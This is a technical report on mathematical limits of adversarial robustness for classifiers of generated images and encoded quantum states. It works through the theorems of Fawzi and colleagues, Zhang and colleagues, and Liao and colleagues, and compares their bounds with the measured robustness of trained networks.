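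A classifier could exploit some of this unevenness. Wang and Ponce found that the most stretched directions were similar throughout the latent space, especially in DCGAN and related designs, so a boundary perpendicular to one of them would be comparatively robust almost everywhere. But the task determines where the boundaries must go, whether or not the generator strongly stretches the directions perpendicular to them. In face generators, the most stretched directions control features such as head direction, sex and age, while weaker ones control shading and background.

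Odena, Buckman and colleagues (2018), in *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, compared the largest squared stretch with the smallest in GANs trained on handwritten digits. The logarithm of this ratio ranged from about 12 to 20 across latent vectors. If the logarithms are natural, the largest stretch was about 400 to 22,000 times the smallest. This ratio is less informative about the bound, because a direction that hardly affects the image can make it very large without changing L. They also found that a penalty on uneven stretching raised average image quality across training runs but did not improve the best runs, so good images do not seem to require extreme unevenness.

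Stretching also varies from place to place. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, measured stretching in the decoders of latent diffusion models. Their measure, which combines the most stretched directions, was almost uniform for celebrity faces but varied more for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These measurements cover only the decoder, which is the last stage of generation, and not the full process from Gaussian noise to image.

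The generator may be steepest where labels change. Coeurdoux, Dobigeon and Chainais (2023), in *Normalizing Flow Sampling with Langevin Dynamics in the Latent Space*, proved that the largest stretching factor must grow without limit as smooth generators approach a distribution with separate clusters. They connect the steep regions with the borders between latent cells. A path from one class to another would then cross a steep region, but the generator could stretch distances much less along most of the path, so multiplying the whole latent distance by L would overstate the distance between the images.

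In their experiments, Fawzi and colleagues let the modulus of continuity fail for a small share of latent vectors and weaken the bound by that share, as with the local Lipschitz constant. This excludes rare steep places, but the modulus must still cover the worst direction at every other latent vector. They believe the resulting bound on image distance is not tight, unlike the bound on latent distance.

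## Does the result extend to arbitrary perturbations, several classifiers, imperfect generators and quantum data?

The main 2018 theorem limits in-distribution robustness for one classifier at a time, on data that follow the generator's distribution exactly. Fawzi and colleagues relax these conditions in three further theorems. If the perturbed image can be one that the generator cannot produce, the best achievable robustness falls by at most half. If two classifiers usually agree, the same perturbation can fool both on most of the data. Any error in the generator adds directly to the limit on average robustness. Liao and colleagues extend the argument to quantum classifiers and find a limit that falls much more slowly with the size of the system than earlier work had suggested, which makes the proof of vulnerability weaker but does not prove that these classifiers are robust.

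### Arbitrary perturbations

Limits on in-distribution robustness also apply to unconstrained robustness, but unconstrained robustness can be much smaller. In the circle example, suppose a classifier labels points on the circle "left" or "right" as before but labels every point more than 0.001 from the circle "left". The in-distribution robustness of (1, 0) is still 1.41, but a step of just over 0.001 away from the circle changes its label. So a much lower limit on unconstrained robustness might seem possible.

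Theorem 2 shows that no such limit can hold for every classifier, because a simple modification repairs classifiers like this one. Given any classifier f, the modified classifier f̃ first moves its input to the nearest generator output and then applies f:

f̃(x) = f(g(z\*)), where z\* minimises ‖g(z) − x‖.

The first step projects the image onto the generator's range, the set of all its outputs. Images already in the range are unchanged, so f̃ labels generated data as f does and has the same in-distribution robustness. For every generated x, the unconstrained robustness of f̃ is at least r_in(x)/2.

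The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let x′ be any image that f̃ labels differently from x, and let y be the generator output nearest to x′. Since x is also a generator output, it cannot be nearer to x′ than y is, so

‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − y‖ ≤ 2‖x − x′‖.

The label of x′ under f̃ is f(y). If this differs from the label of x, then y must be at least r_in(x) away from x, so x′ must be at least r_in(x)/2 away from x.

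On the circle, projection turns the fragile classifier back into the left-right classifier of the whole plane. The unconstrained robustness of (1, 0) rises from 0.001 to 1, which is 71% of its in-distribution robustness. The factor of one half is exact, for example, when the generator's outputs form a hairpin with two parallel legs that f labels differently. A point halfway between the legs is equally close to both, so a perturbation of half the distance between them reaches the projected classifier's decision boundary.

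Fawzi and colleagues present the projection as a practical way to make classifiers more robust. They cite Defense-GAN, a 2018 defence of this kind, as evidence that it works when the generator is accurate. The guarantee covers only images in the generator's range, and real photographs are usually outside it. Projecting a photograph may change its label even without an attack.

Projection is also hard to compute. In *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) studied generators built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. They proved that deciding whether such a network with four layers can output a given point is NP-complete. This means that a fast general method for this problem could be used to solve every other problem in the class NP quickly.

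The proof encodes a logical formula in the network. In the version in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Duman Keles and Hegde, 2023), each of n latent variables stands for a true-or-false variable, with 1 for true and −1 for false. The network clips the latent variables to between −1 and 1 and has two outputs. The first is zero if the assignment satisfies every clause of the formula, and the second is the sum of the absolute values of the clipped variables. The network can output (0, n) only if every clipped variable is exactly 1 or −1 and the assignment satisfies the formula. Finding the nearest output to (0, n) would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution.

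Duman Keles and Hegde extended the hardness result to deciding whether any output lies within a given distance of a target. They also concluded that the running time must grow exponentially with the number of latent variables, but they assumed the exponential time hypothesis or a stronger version of it. Both are conjectures about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve logical formulas. OpenAI refuted both in October 2026, so the exponential estimates no longer have a proof. They could still be correct, because a false hypothesis can have true consequences (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The refutation doesn't affect the NP-hardness result, which rules out a fast general method unless P = NP. That question was still open in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

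These results concern the worst case, and some generators are easy to invert. Lei and colleagues proved that solving equations layer by layer recovers the latent vector with high probability if the weights are random and each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. Their proof assumes an exact output of the generator, but an attacker's image usually lies outside the generator's range. For such images, their bound on the error can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Trained generators do not have random weights, and they are usually inverted by gradient descent on the latent vector, which can stop at a local minimum. Lei and colleagues reported that gradient descent took several minutes on average for one handwritten digit and sometimes needed several restarts.

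If the search is imperfect and returns an output up to τ farther away than the nearest one, the same triangle inequality gives a guarantee of only (r_in(x) − τ)/2, provided that the unperturbed image keeps its label. The guarantee disappears once τ reaches r_in(x).

### Several classifiers

Perturbations that an attacker computes for one neural network often fool others too, a phenomenon known as transferability. Theorem 3 concerns two classifiers, f and h, that disagree on at most a share δ of the generated data, as they must if each has an error rate of at most δ/2. Suppose also that no label of f covers more than 1/2 − δ of the data. Then for at least

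1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2) − 2δ

of the data, a single perturbation of size at most η changes both classifiers' labels.

The proof fixes a label i and considers the set A of latent vectors that neither classifier labels i. If f gives label i to a share p_i of the data, A has probability at least 1 − p_i − δ, which is at least a half. Enlarging A by a latent distance t reaches all but a share q = √(π/2) · exp(−t²/2) of the vectors outside A, by the same estimate as for a single classifier. If both classifiers label a reached vector i, shifting it into A changes both labels. The proof discards the vectors that only one classifier labels i. Over all labels, it discards each disagreement twice, once under f's label and once under h's, so the discarded probability totals 2δ.

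That loss is larger than necessary. Disagreements also count twice in the total probability of the vectors outside A, so the total is 1 plus the share of disagreements, but the published proof rounds it down to 1. Keeping the extra term reduces the loss from 2δ to (1 + q)δ. If two classifiers each have an error rate of 5%, δ is at most 10%. At η = 2L, the published formula then guarantees a shared perturbation for 63% of the data, and the refined formula guarantees one for 71%.

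The condition on class sizes excludes every two-class task in which the classifiers ever disagree, because two shares below a half cannot add up to 1. Fawzi and colleagues impose it only to simplify the formula. For example, if both classifiers choose the first label on 45% of the data, the second on another 45%, and disagree on the rest, applying the isoperimetric inequality directly guarantees a shared perturbation of size 2L for at least 84% of the data.

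Fawzi and colleagues describe Theorem 3 as a theoretical explanation for transferability, but it proves only that shared perturbations exist. Such a perturbation depends on the image and on both classifiers, since it moves the image to a point where both labels change. An attacker who knows only f would look for a small perturbation that changes f's label, and that perturbation need not change h's.

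For example, let h divide the data into ten equal classes, and let f agree with h except in parallel slabs of latent space, 0.001 thick and 0.1 apart. The classifiers disagree on about 1% of the data, so at a latent distance of 2 the theorem guarantees a shared perturbation for at least 81% of the data. But every latent vector lies within 0.05 of a slab, so the nearest change in f's label is almost always at a slab, where h's label stays the same. Hardly any of the smallest perturbations for f would therefore transfer to h.

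Attackers without access to a network can train their own, attack it and try the resulting images on the target, as West, Tsang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning*. They mention a conjecture that this works because separately trained networks learn the same informative but fragile features of the data. If so, whether an attack transfers depends on what the networks learn, which a theorem about arbitrary classifiers cannot account for.

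### Imperfect generators

Real images do not follow a generator's distribution exactly. Theorem 4 measures the mismatch by the 1-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance ‖X − X′‖ over all ways of pairing real images X with generated images X′, where X follows the real distribution and X′ follows the generator's.

If this distance is at most δ and ω is concave, the average unconstrained robustness of real images satisfies

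E[r_unc(x)] ≤ ω(the sum over i of [φ(a_i) − a_i · Φ(−a_i)]) + δ.

As before, φ is the standard normal density and Φ(a_i) is the share of generated data without label i. The sum is the limit on average latent distance given in the second section's table. For two equal classes, both a_i are zero and each class contributes φ(0) = 0.40, so for a Lipschitz generator the limit is 0.80L + δ. For ten equal classes, it is 0.47L + δ.

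The proof starts from a real image X and its generated partner X′. If the classifier labels them differently, X′ is an adversarial example for X at distance ‖X − X′‖. If it gives them the same label, the generator output nearest to X′ with a different label is an adversarial example for X. In either case, the average distance is at most δ plus the average in-distribution robustness of generated images. Because ω is concave, the average of ω over latent distances is at most ω of the average latent distance. The result concerns unconstrained robustness because a real image outside the generator's range has no latent vector to shift.

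For five or more equal classes, Fawzi and colleagues also give a simpler expression for the number inside ω, log(4π log K)/√(2 log K). This expression falls as the number of classes K grows, so the limit shrinks towards δ, but it is very loose. For ten classes it gives 1.57 instead of 0.47. The two-class value of 0.80 applies whenever no label covers more than half of the generated data, and it gives a tighter limit than the simpler expression until K reaches about 300 billion.

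The bound is uninformative once δ is comparable to the distance between images of different classes. For example, suppose half the real data lie at −1 on a line and half at 1. No classifier that separates the two points can have an average robustness above 1. A smooth generator can only approximate these data. For one that multiplies a single latent variable by L and cuts off the result at −1 and 1, an original calculation gives the following limits.

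| L | δ | Limit on average robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 8.02 |

A generator cannot be both accurate and gently sloped, so none of the limits rules anything out. At L = 0.5 the limit is almost exactly 1, but δ makes up most of it.

Sensor noise alone can make δ noticeable for photographs. The average distance from a real image to the nearest generator output is a lower bound on δ. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If each number contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a smooth generator with 100 latent variables can reproduce hardly any of that noise, so δ is at least about 0.55. That is 2% of the norm of a mid-grey image, not counting any error in shapes or colours. By comparison, Fawzi and colleagues calculate that a quarter of generated CIFAR-10 images must have a robustness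 of at most 10% of the typical norm, but they do not estimate δ for their generators.

The class shares in the formula are also computed from the generated images. If a classifier divides the real images evenly but gives nearly all generated images the same label, the theorem's upper bound on its average robustness is much higher.

### Quantum data

A quantum classifier takes as input the state of n qubits, which is a list of 2ⁿ complex numbers whose squared magnitudes add up to 1. The classifier measures many copies of the state and chooses the label whose outcome is most probable. Liao and colleagues measure perturbations by the trace norm of the difference between two states. This norm ranges from 0 for identical states to 2 for states that a single measurement can always tell apart. Half the norm is the most that the probability of any measurement outcome can differ between the two states.

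In 2020 Liu and Wittek studied quantum states drawn uniformly from the whole space and found that the limit on robustness falls exponentially with the number of qubits, n. They used the error-region definition. Liao and colleagues proved a similar result for prediction changes, and their formula implies that if no label covers more than half of the states, half of the states must lie within about 10.5/2ⁿ of a label change. West and colleagues repeat the 2⁻ⁿ rate in their review.

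The decline is exponential, but this rate is too fast. Liao and colleagues represent a random state as a random rotation of a fixed starting state. They correctly show that changing the rotation by order 2^(−n/2) is enough to change the label. But they then convert this into a distance between states with an inequality from Liu and Wittek that is false for more than one qubit. The inequality implies that any rotation taking the starting state to a perfectly distinguishable one has a squared distance of at least 2 · 2ⁿ from no rotation. A quarter turn in only two of the 2ⁿ coordinates can do this with a squared distance of 4.

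An original calculation confirms the problem. Suppose a classifier labels each state by whether the probability of finding every qubit in the state 0 is above or below its median. Half of all random states are more than 0.63 × 2^(−n/2) from the nearest state with the other label. For 20 qubits that distance is about 0.0006, roughly 60 times the published limit. Without the faulty step, the proof gives a limit of order 2^(−n/2).

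Liao and colleagues argue that neither exponential result matters much in practice, because nobody classifies uniformly random states. States that encode images have measure zero in the whole space. A classifier of handwritten 0s and 1s could give every other state a third label, which would cover almost the whole space, and nothing would follow from the theorem.

They therefore replace the uniform distribution with a generator in two stages. The first, g₁, turns a Gaussian latent vector into a greyscale image with n pixels. The second, g₂, encodes each pixel value u, between 0 and 1, in its own qubit as

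cos(πu/2)|0⟩ + sin(πu/2)|1⟩,

where |0⟩ and |1⟩ are the qubit's two basic states. A black pixel becomes |0⟩, a white one becomes |1⟩, and grey pixels become mixtures of the two. The combined map from latent vectors to quantum states is a generator like any other, so the isoperimetric argument applies. If no label covers more than half of the data and at most a share 1 − γ is vulnerable at distance ε, their Theorem 2 states that

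ε ≤ ω(√(ln(π/(2γ²)))).

This is the 2018 paper's simple formula, solved for the distance. For γ = 1/2, it implies that half of the encoded images lie within ω(1.36) of a label change.

To see how this limit depends on n, Liao and colleagues relate ω to the image generator's own modulus ω₁, which measures changes in an image by the sum of the absolute changes of all its pixels. They prove that

ω(τ) ≥ √(1 − cos²ⁿ(πω₁(τ)/(2n))).

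If ω₁(τ) stays constant as n grows, the right-hand side falls in proportion to 1/√n. They conclude that robustness decreases only as 1/√n for realistic data, and that this offers quantum machine learning "some relief from adversarial attacks".

The two results do not support that conclusion. Theorem 2 gives an upper bound on robustness, and the inequality for ω shows only that this bound is at least about 1/√n. A classifier could be far less robust than that and still satisfy both. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is usually not tight and that actual robustness could be smaller.

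The ceiling can also be far above 1/√n, even if ω₁ is constant. That estimate assumes that a change in the image is spread evenly over all pixels. With 784 pixels, as in an MNIST digit, a total change of 1 spread evenly moves the quantum state by 0.11. Changing a single pixel from black to white is also a total change of 1, but it moves the state by 2, the maximum, whatever the number of pixels.

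A constant ω₁ is a strong assumption. It means that a given latent step changes the image by the same total amount at every resolution, so the average change per pixel must shrink as 1/n. But enlarging images by copying each pixel into a block, as in the second section, multiplies the total change by the number of copies. If a latent step changes every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1, the distance between the two encoded states is almost exactly 2, which makes the ceiling vacuous, and adding pixels brings the distance even closer to 2.

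Euclidean distance gives a clearer result. The trace norm between two encoded images is at most π times the Euclidean distance between the images, for any number of pixels. If the image generator has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant L, the combined generator's constant is therefore at most πL. With two equal classes, half of the states must lie within about 2.1L (0.67πL) of a label change. This limit falls as pixels are added only if L falls.

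Images of pure noise show that robustness need not fall at all. The generator of independent, evenly distributed pixels from the second section has L = 0.40 for every n, so half of the encoded images must lie within 0.85 of a label change. A classifier that measures only the first pixel's qubit comes close to this limit. To change a label that it chooses with probability p, an attacker must lower p to a half, which takes a perturbation of trace norm at least 2p − 1. For half of the images, 2p − 1 is at least 0.71. The best median robustness for two equal classes is therefore between 0.71 and 0.85, however many qubits there are.

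The relation between confidence and distance holds for every two-class quantum classifier. If the classifier labels a state with 90% probability, that state lies at least 0.8 from a label change. So if half of the data must lie within 0.1 of a label change, no such classifier can label those states with a probability above 55%.

All these distances apply to an attacker who alters the quantum state. If the attacker changes the image before it is encoded, the encoder and the quantum classifier together act as an image classifier. As Liao and colleagues note, the 2018 bounds then apply directly, in the usual image distances.

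The projection defence is harder to extend to quantum data. Liao and colleagues know of no efficient way to find the encoded image closest to an arbitrary quantum state, so they propose measuring each qubit separately and fitting pixel values to the results. Their guarantee for this substitute weakens as qubits are added. For 784 qubits and an in-distribution robustness of 1, it ensures an unconstrained robustness of only about 0.00016, whereas exact projection would ensure 0.5.

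Later work has found vulnerability in encoded data under other measures of perturbation size. *Enhancing Quantum Adversarial Robustness by Randomized Encodings* (2022) considers n qubits, each in an independent random state. Changing a fraction of about 1/√n of them is enough to put any classifier at moderate risk. This attack changes a small share of the qubits but can be very large in trace norm, since flipping a single qubit from |0⟩ to |1⟩ already gives the maximum of 2.

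Experiments also show that quantum classifiers are easy to fool. West and colleagues describe simulations by Lu and colleagues in which attacks reduced a quantum classifier's accuracy on two handwritten digits to zero, while the attacked states stayed close to the originals. On a real quantum processor, Ren and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a classifier of quantum states from 100% to 25%.

*Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes certified lower bounds on robustness, which a guarantee needs, from the upper bounds that successful attacks provide. The survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) describes two sources of guarantees. One is quantum hypothesis testing, which limits how well any measurement can distinguish two similar states. The other is deliberately added noise, which limits how much a small perturbation can affect the output.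 *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers* (2024) instead relates the average effect of a local perturbation to how thoroughly a circuit spreads information among its qubits. This average can be small even if some inputs are highly vulnerable.

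## What changes when each class has its own generator?

The theorems so far assume that one smooth generator produces every class. Zhang and colleagues give each class its own generator, so the generators can be smooth even if the classes lie far apart. Their theorem limits the robustness only of classifiers that make mistakes, whereas the 2018 theorem also covers classifiers with no errors. For example, if a classifier mislabels at least 5% of every class, at most 74% of the data can stay correctly labeled under all perturbations within a radius equal to the local Lipschitz constant.

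### Separate latent spaces

A single continuous generator that produces images of both badgers and zebras must also produce a continuous range of images between them. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) argues that the classes in most labelled datasets have gaps between them, although handwritten 1s and 7s do blend into each other.

Suppose the data form two round Gaussian clouds with standard deviation 1 and centres 10 apart. By the isoperimetric inequality, any single generator of both clouds has an L of at least e^12.5, or about 270,000, because it must leave the gap between them almost empty. The 2018 theorem then guarantees that 95% of the data lie within 540,000 of a label change, which is useless at this scale. If each cloud has its own generator, each generator only has to add its cloud's centre to each latent vector, so each has L = 1.

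A conditional generator consists of generators g_1, …, g_K and class probabilities p_1, …, p_K. It produces a data point by picking class i with probability p_i, drawing a standard Gaussian latent vector z and outputting g_i(z). In practice, a single network often serves as all K generators. The network that Zhang and colleagues used for handwritten digits takes 100 Gaussian numbers as input, plus ten numbers that indicate the class.

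One could describe the same model as a single generator with an extra latent variable that selects the class. The output of that generator jumps wherever the selected class changes, so Fawzi and colleagues suggest viewing conditional models as non-smooth. Their bound would therefore not rule out a classifier that is robust to perturbations smaller than the jump.

Separate generators also tend to be smoother because images vary less within a class than between classes. Zhang and colleagues estimated local Lipschitz constants of 7.8 to 11.0 for generators of individual digits, compared with 27 for a single generator of all ten.

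### Smoothness near most latent vectors

The theorem requires each generator to be smooth only near most latent vectors. For a radius r, the generator g_i has local Lipschitz constant L_i with probability at least 1 − δ if

P(‖g_i(z′) − g_i(z)‖ ≤ L_i · ‖z′ − z‖ for every z′ within r of z) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the Gaussian vector z, so δ limits the share of latent vectors that have a violation nearby.

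For example, let a generator with one latent variable output z if z is below 3 and z + 100 otherwise. This generator has no finite Lipschitz constant. But with r = 0.5, a local constant of 1 works for every z outside the interval from 2.5 to 3.5, which has Gaussian probability 0.6%. With r = 1, the excluded interval runs from 2 to 4 and has probability 2.3%. A larger radius generally requires a larger δ or a larger L_i.

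The radius r limits the size of the perturbations the theorem covers. For a perturbation of size ε, the proof uses latent steps of length ε/L_i, which can be no longer than r, so ε can be at most r·L_i. The digit estimates above use r = 0.5, so they apply only to perturbations up to 0.5 L_i.

### How errors spread within a class

The 2018 proof chooses a label and enlarges the set of latent vectors that have any other label. This can fail when a generator produces only one class, because an accurate classifier may give every image the same label, leaving that set empty. Zhang and colleagues instead enlarge the error region, which is the set of images that the classifier mislabels.

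The adversarial risk at ε is the probability that a data point lies within ε of the error region. It includes points that the classifier already mislabels, since their distance to an error is zero. If e_i is the classifier's error rate on class i, Theorem 4.3 states that

adversarial risk ≥ the sum over i of p_i · Φ(Φ⁻¹(e_i) + ε/L_i) − δ.

To prove it, take one class i and let A_i be the set of latent vectors z for which g_i(z) lies in the error region. A_i has Gaussian probability e_i. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, enlarging A_i by the latent distance ε/L_i gives a set with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(e_i) + ε/L_i).

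Each vector z in the enlarged set lies within ε/L_i of some z′ in A_i. This distance is at most r, so unless z is one of the exceptional vectors, the local Lipschitz condition puts g_i(z′) within L_i · ε/L_i = ε of g_i(z). The classifier mislabels g_i(z′), so g_i(z) is vulnerable. Discarding the exceptional vectors removes at most δ from the vulnerable share of the class. Weighting each class's share by its probability p_i and summing gives the theorem. The total loss is at most δ because the class probabilities sum to 1.

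For a class with a 5% error rate and a perturbation of size L_i, the vulnerable share is at least Φ(−1.645 + 1), or 26% before subtracting δ. This includes the original 5% and another 21% that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close to an error. Applying the 2018 proof to this latent space, with "right" and "wrong" as the two labels, gives the same 21%. The new theorem is thus the old argument applied once for each class, with a very uneven division between the two labels.

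The limit is exact if the generator only rotates, shifts and uniformly scales, and the errors fill a half-space of the latent space. For other error regions of the same probability, more of the class lies within a given distance of an error. If the 5% of errors lie in two opposite half-spaces, 34% of the class is within L_i of an error. If the errors are the longest 5% of latent vectors in 100 dimensions, the share is about 40%. This limit does not have the gap that the 2018 bound leaves with three or more classes, because each class has its own latent space and the errors can form a half-space in every one.

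Real errors may not take this favourable shape. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors of leading classifiers tend to fall on images whose labels are uncertain. Considering only such error regions gave more accurate estimates of intrinsic robustness than ignoring the labels.

The perturbed image in the proof comes from the same class's generator as the original, so the theorem limits in-distribution robustness as well as robustness to arbitrary perturbations. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the best achievable robustness is the same for both kinds of perturbation, without the factor of two that separated them in the 2018 paper. For any classifier, they construct another that gives generated images the same labels and every other image its true label, so an attacker finds no new errors outside the generators' range.

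This construction proves only that such a classifier exists, since building it would require the true label of every possible image. The argument also leaves out errors in other classes. In-distribution risk is defined only over images from the original class's generator, but an arbitrary perturbation could reach a mislabelled image from a neighbouring class. The two values are therefore sure to agree only if the classes are more than ε apart.

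### Why concentrated errors do less damage

Theorem 4.4 turns this result into limits on intrinsic robustness, the best robust accuracy of any classifier in a given family. Let L be the largest of the constants L_i, and write

h(e) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + ε/L)

for the smallest possible vulnerable share of a class with error rate e, ignoring δ. If the classifier's error rate is at least α in every class, then each class has a vulnerable share of at least h(α), because h increases with e. The first limit follows directly:

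intrinsic robustness ≤ 1 + δ − h(α).

If only the average error rate must be at least α, the classifier may distribute its errors unevenly. The best distribution minimises the sum of p_i · h(e_i) while keeping the sum of p_i · e_i at α or more. With t = ε/L, the slope of h is

h′(e) = exp(−t · Φ⁻¹(e) − t²/2).

The slope of h falls as e rises, so h is concave. The first errors in a class make more correctly labelled data vulnerable than later ones do, because later errors can lie next to earlier ones, where the surrounding data is already vulnerable. At t = 1, an error rate of 5% makes 26% of a class vulnerable, while a rate of 10% makes only 39% vulnerable. If two equal classes each have a 5% error rate, moving all the errors into one class therefore reduces the total vulnerable share from 26% to 19.5%.

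In general, moving errors from the class with the lower error rate to the one with the higher rate never increases the sum, provided that the average stays the same. One can continue until the first class has no errors left or the second has nothing left to mislabel. Zhang and colleagues assume that α is no larger than any p_i, so that any single class could hold all the errors. The best case then puts them all in one class, which gives

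intrinsic robustness ≤ 1 + δ − the minimum over i of p_i · h(α/p_i).

The minimum always occurs at the smallest class. A given number of errors produces the highest error rate e in that class. Because h is concave, h(e)/e falls as e rises, so each error endangers the least data there.

If some classes hold less than a fraction α of the data, the best case can include classes that the classifier mislabels entirely, and a perturbation cannot make those classes any worse. One experiment by Zhang and colleagues sets α at 15% for ten classes of photographs. Ten classes cannot each hold 15% of the data, so the assumption fails and only the limit for errors in every class applies.

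As perturbations grow, the limit on robust accuracy falls towards δ if the classifier makes errors in every class, but it never falls below 1 − p_i (90% for ten equal classes) if all the errors are in class i. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is unattainable for high-dimensional data if L stays constant and perturbations grow more slowly than the dimension. Theorem 4.4 supports this only if the perturbations still grow indefinitely and the classifier makes errors in every class.

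### An error rate of 5%

For α = 5% and ε/L = 1, h(α) is 0.26, so robust accuracy is at most 74% if δ is negligible. Zhang and colleagues report 75% and apply it to any classifier with an initial risk of at least 5%, but the bound requires an error rate of at least 5% in every class. If the error rate is 5% only on average, this report's own calculation from the second formula gives higher limits on robust accuracy.

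| Equal classes | Error rate in the affected class | Share of that class within L of an error | Limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 39% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 25% | 63% | 87.4% |
| 10 | 50% | 84% | 91.6% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |

The two Gaussian clouds show that 75% is not a valid limit for the average. Suppose a classifier is wrong only in the outermost tenth of one cloud, beyond a flat cut on the side away from the other cloud. Its average error rate is 5%, and its robust accuracy at ε = 1 is 80.5%, which exceeds 75%. With twenty classes, the classifier can mislabel one class completely and be perfectly robust on the rest, so the limit on robust accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy.

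A ratio of 1 also corresponds to a very large perturbation for the generators that Zhang and colleagues measured. The generators' highest local constants are 11.0 for digits and 14.9 for photographs, while Zhang and colleagues test classifiers with perturbations of at most 3.

An earlier bound already treated classes separately. Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, covered any class distribution with the T2 property described in the second section, including the output of a separate Lipschitz generator for each class. (Dohmatob identifies this with the 2018 setting of Fawzi and colleagues, although they use one generator for all classes.) The formula limits robust accuracy on a class with error rate e to

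exp(−(ε/L − √(2 log(1/e)))²/2)

once ε/L exceeds √(2 log(1/e)). At a 5% error rate this threshold is 2.45, and the limit does not fall below the ordinary accuracy of 95% until ε/L reaches 2.77. At that distance, Theorem 4.3 with a global Lipschitz constant already limits robust accuracy to 13%. Dohmatob's result covers many more distributions, but for Gaussian latent vectors the isoperimetric inequality is much sharper.

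### The exemption for perfect classifiers

If a classifier makes no errors, Φ⁻¹(e_i) is minus infinity for every class and the theorem allows 100% robust accuracy. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out that every result based on the error-region definition exempts error-free classifiers in this way.

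The guarantee weakens only slowly as the error rate falls. Half of a class must lie within 1.64L of an error if the error rate is 5%, within 2.33L if it is 1%, and within 4.75L if it is one in a million. If the error rate is exactly zero, the isoperimetric inequality gives no bound, because expanding an empty set leaves it empty.

The 2018 theorem applies even to a perfect classifier, because all classes share one latent space and the classifier must change its label somewhere in it. If each class has its own latent space, a perfect classifier can give one label to everything in each space and needs no boundary.

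| | 2018 theorem | Theorem 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | One for all classes, with a modulus of continuity | One for each class, locally Lipschitz with probability at least 1 − δ |
| What is counted | Data within the radius of a different label | Data within the radius of a wrong label, including existing errors |
| What is assumed of the classifier | It uses more than one label on generated data | It mislabels some generated data |
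| What the bound depends on | The share of data with each label, and the latent distance ω⁻¹(η) | Class probabilities, the error rate in each class, ε/L_i and δ |

The exemption matters if the classes are well separated. Suppose each point in the two clouds has the label of the nearer centre. A classifier with a flat boundary midway between the centres is perfect, and 97.7% of the data lie more than 3 units from that boundary. This is consistent with Theorem 4.3, which limits the robustness of a classifier with a given error rate but does not determine whether a better classifier exists.

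Other work looks for conditions under which a robust classifier does exist. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem by Pal and colleagues. Suppose each class has most of its probability in a set of small volume, and its data rarely lie within 2ε of another class's set. A classifier can then choose the class whose set is nearest. A point in its own class's set and more than 2ε from every other set keeps its label under any perturbation of size ε, because it stays within ε of its own class's set and more than ε from the others.

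Emmanouilidis and colleagues apply this to data in which each class is a single Gaussian, the simplest kind of conditional generator. They use ellipsoids as the sets, which gives conditions one can check from the means and covariances. The conditions are sufficient but can be far from necessary. If the two clouds have 100 dimensions, a typical point is 10 from its own centre and only about 14 from the other, so sets large enough to hold most of each cloud overlap. By this report's own calculation, even the best choice of radius guarantees only that some classifier has a robust error of at most about 17% at ε = 1, whereas the flat boundary midway between the centres achieves 0.003%.

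## How do the bounds compare with the robustness of trained classifiers?

Trained classifiers are much less robust than the theorems allow. In the 2018 experiments of Fawzi and colleagues, the upper bound on in-distribution robustness was 11 to 21 times what the tested networks achieved. Zhang and colleagues calculated in 2020 that robust accuracy on one set of generated photographs could be as high as 81.8%, while their best classifier reached 49.1%. The gap comes partly from the classifiers and partly from the bounds, which depend on estimates of how much a trained generator stretches distances.

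### House numbers and small photographs, 2018

Fawzi and colleagues trained a DCGAN, an early type of convolutional GAN, with 100 latent variables on each of two photographic datasets, SVHN and CIFAR-10. SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers, labelled by the central digit. They then tested three networks on each dataset, using an algorithm called DeepFool to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction.

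Every robustness figure is a 25th percentile, so a quarter of the images are at least that vulnerable. Distances between images are divided by the average norm of an image, and latent distances by the average norm of a latent vector. For SVHN the theoretical upper limit on robustness is 0.36, so for any classifier, a change of at most 36% of the average image norm is enough to alter the label of at least a quarter of the generated images.

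| | Error rate | Latent robustness | In-distribution robustness | Unconstrained robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN: theoretical limit** | – | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| LeNet (two convolutional layers) | 11% | 0.0061 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.0061 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.0066 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| **CIFAR-10: theoretical limit** | – | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
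| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

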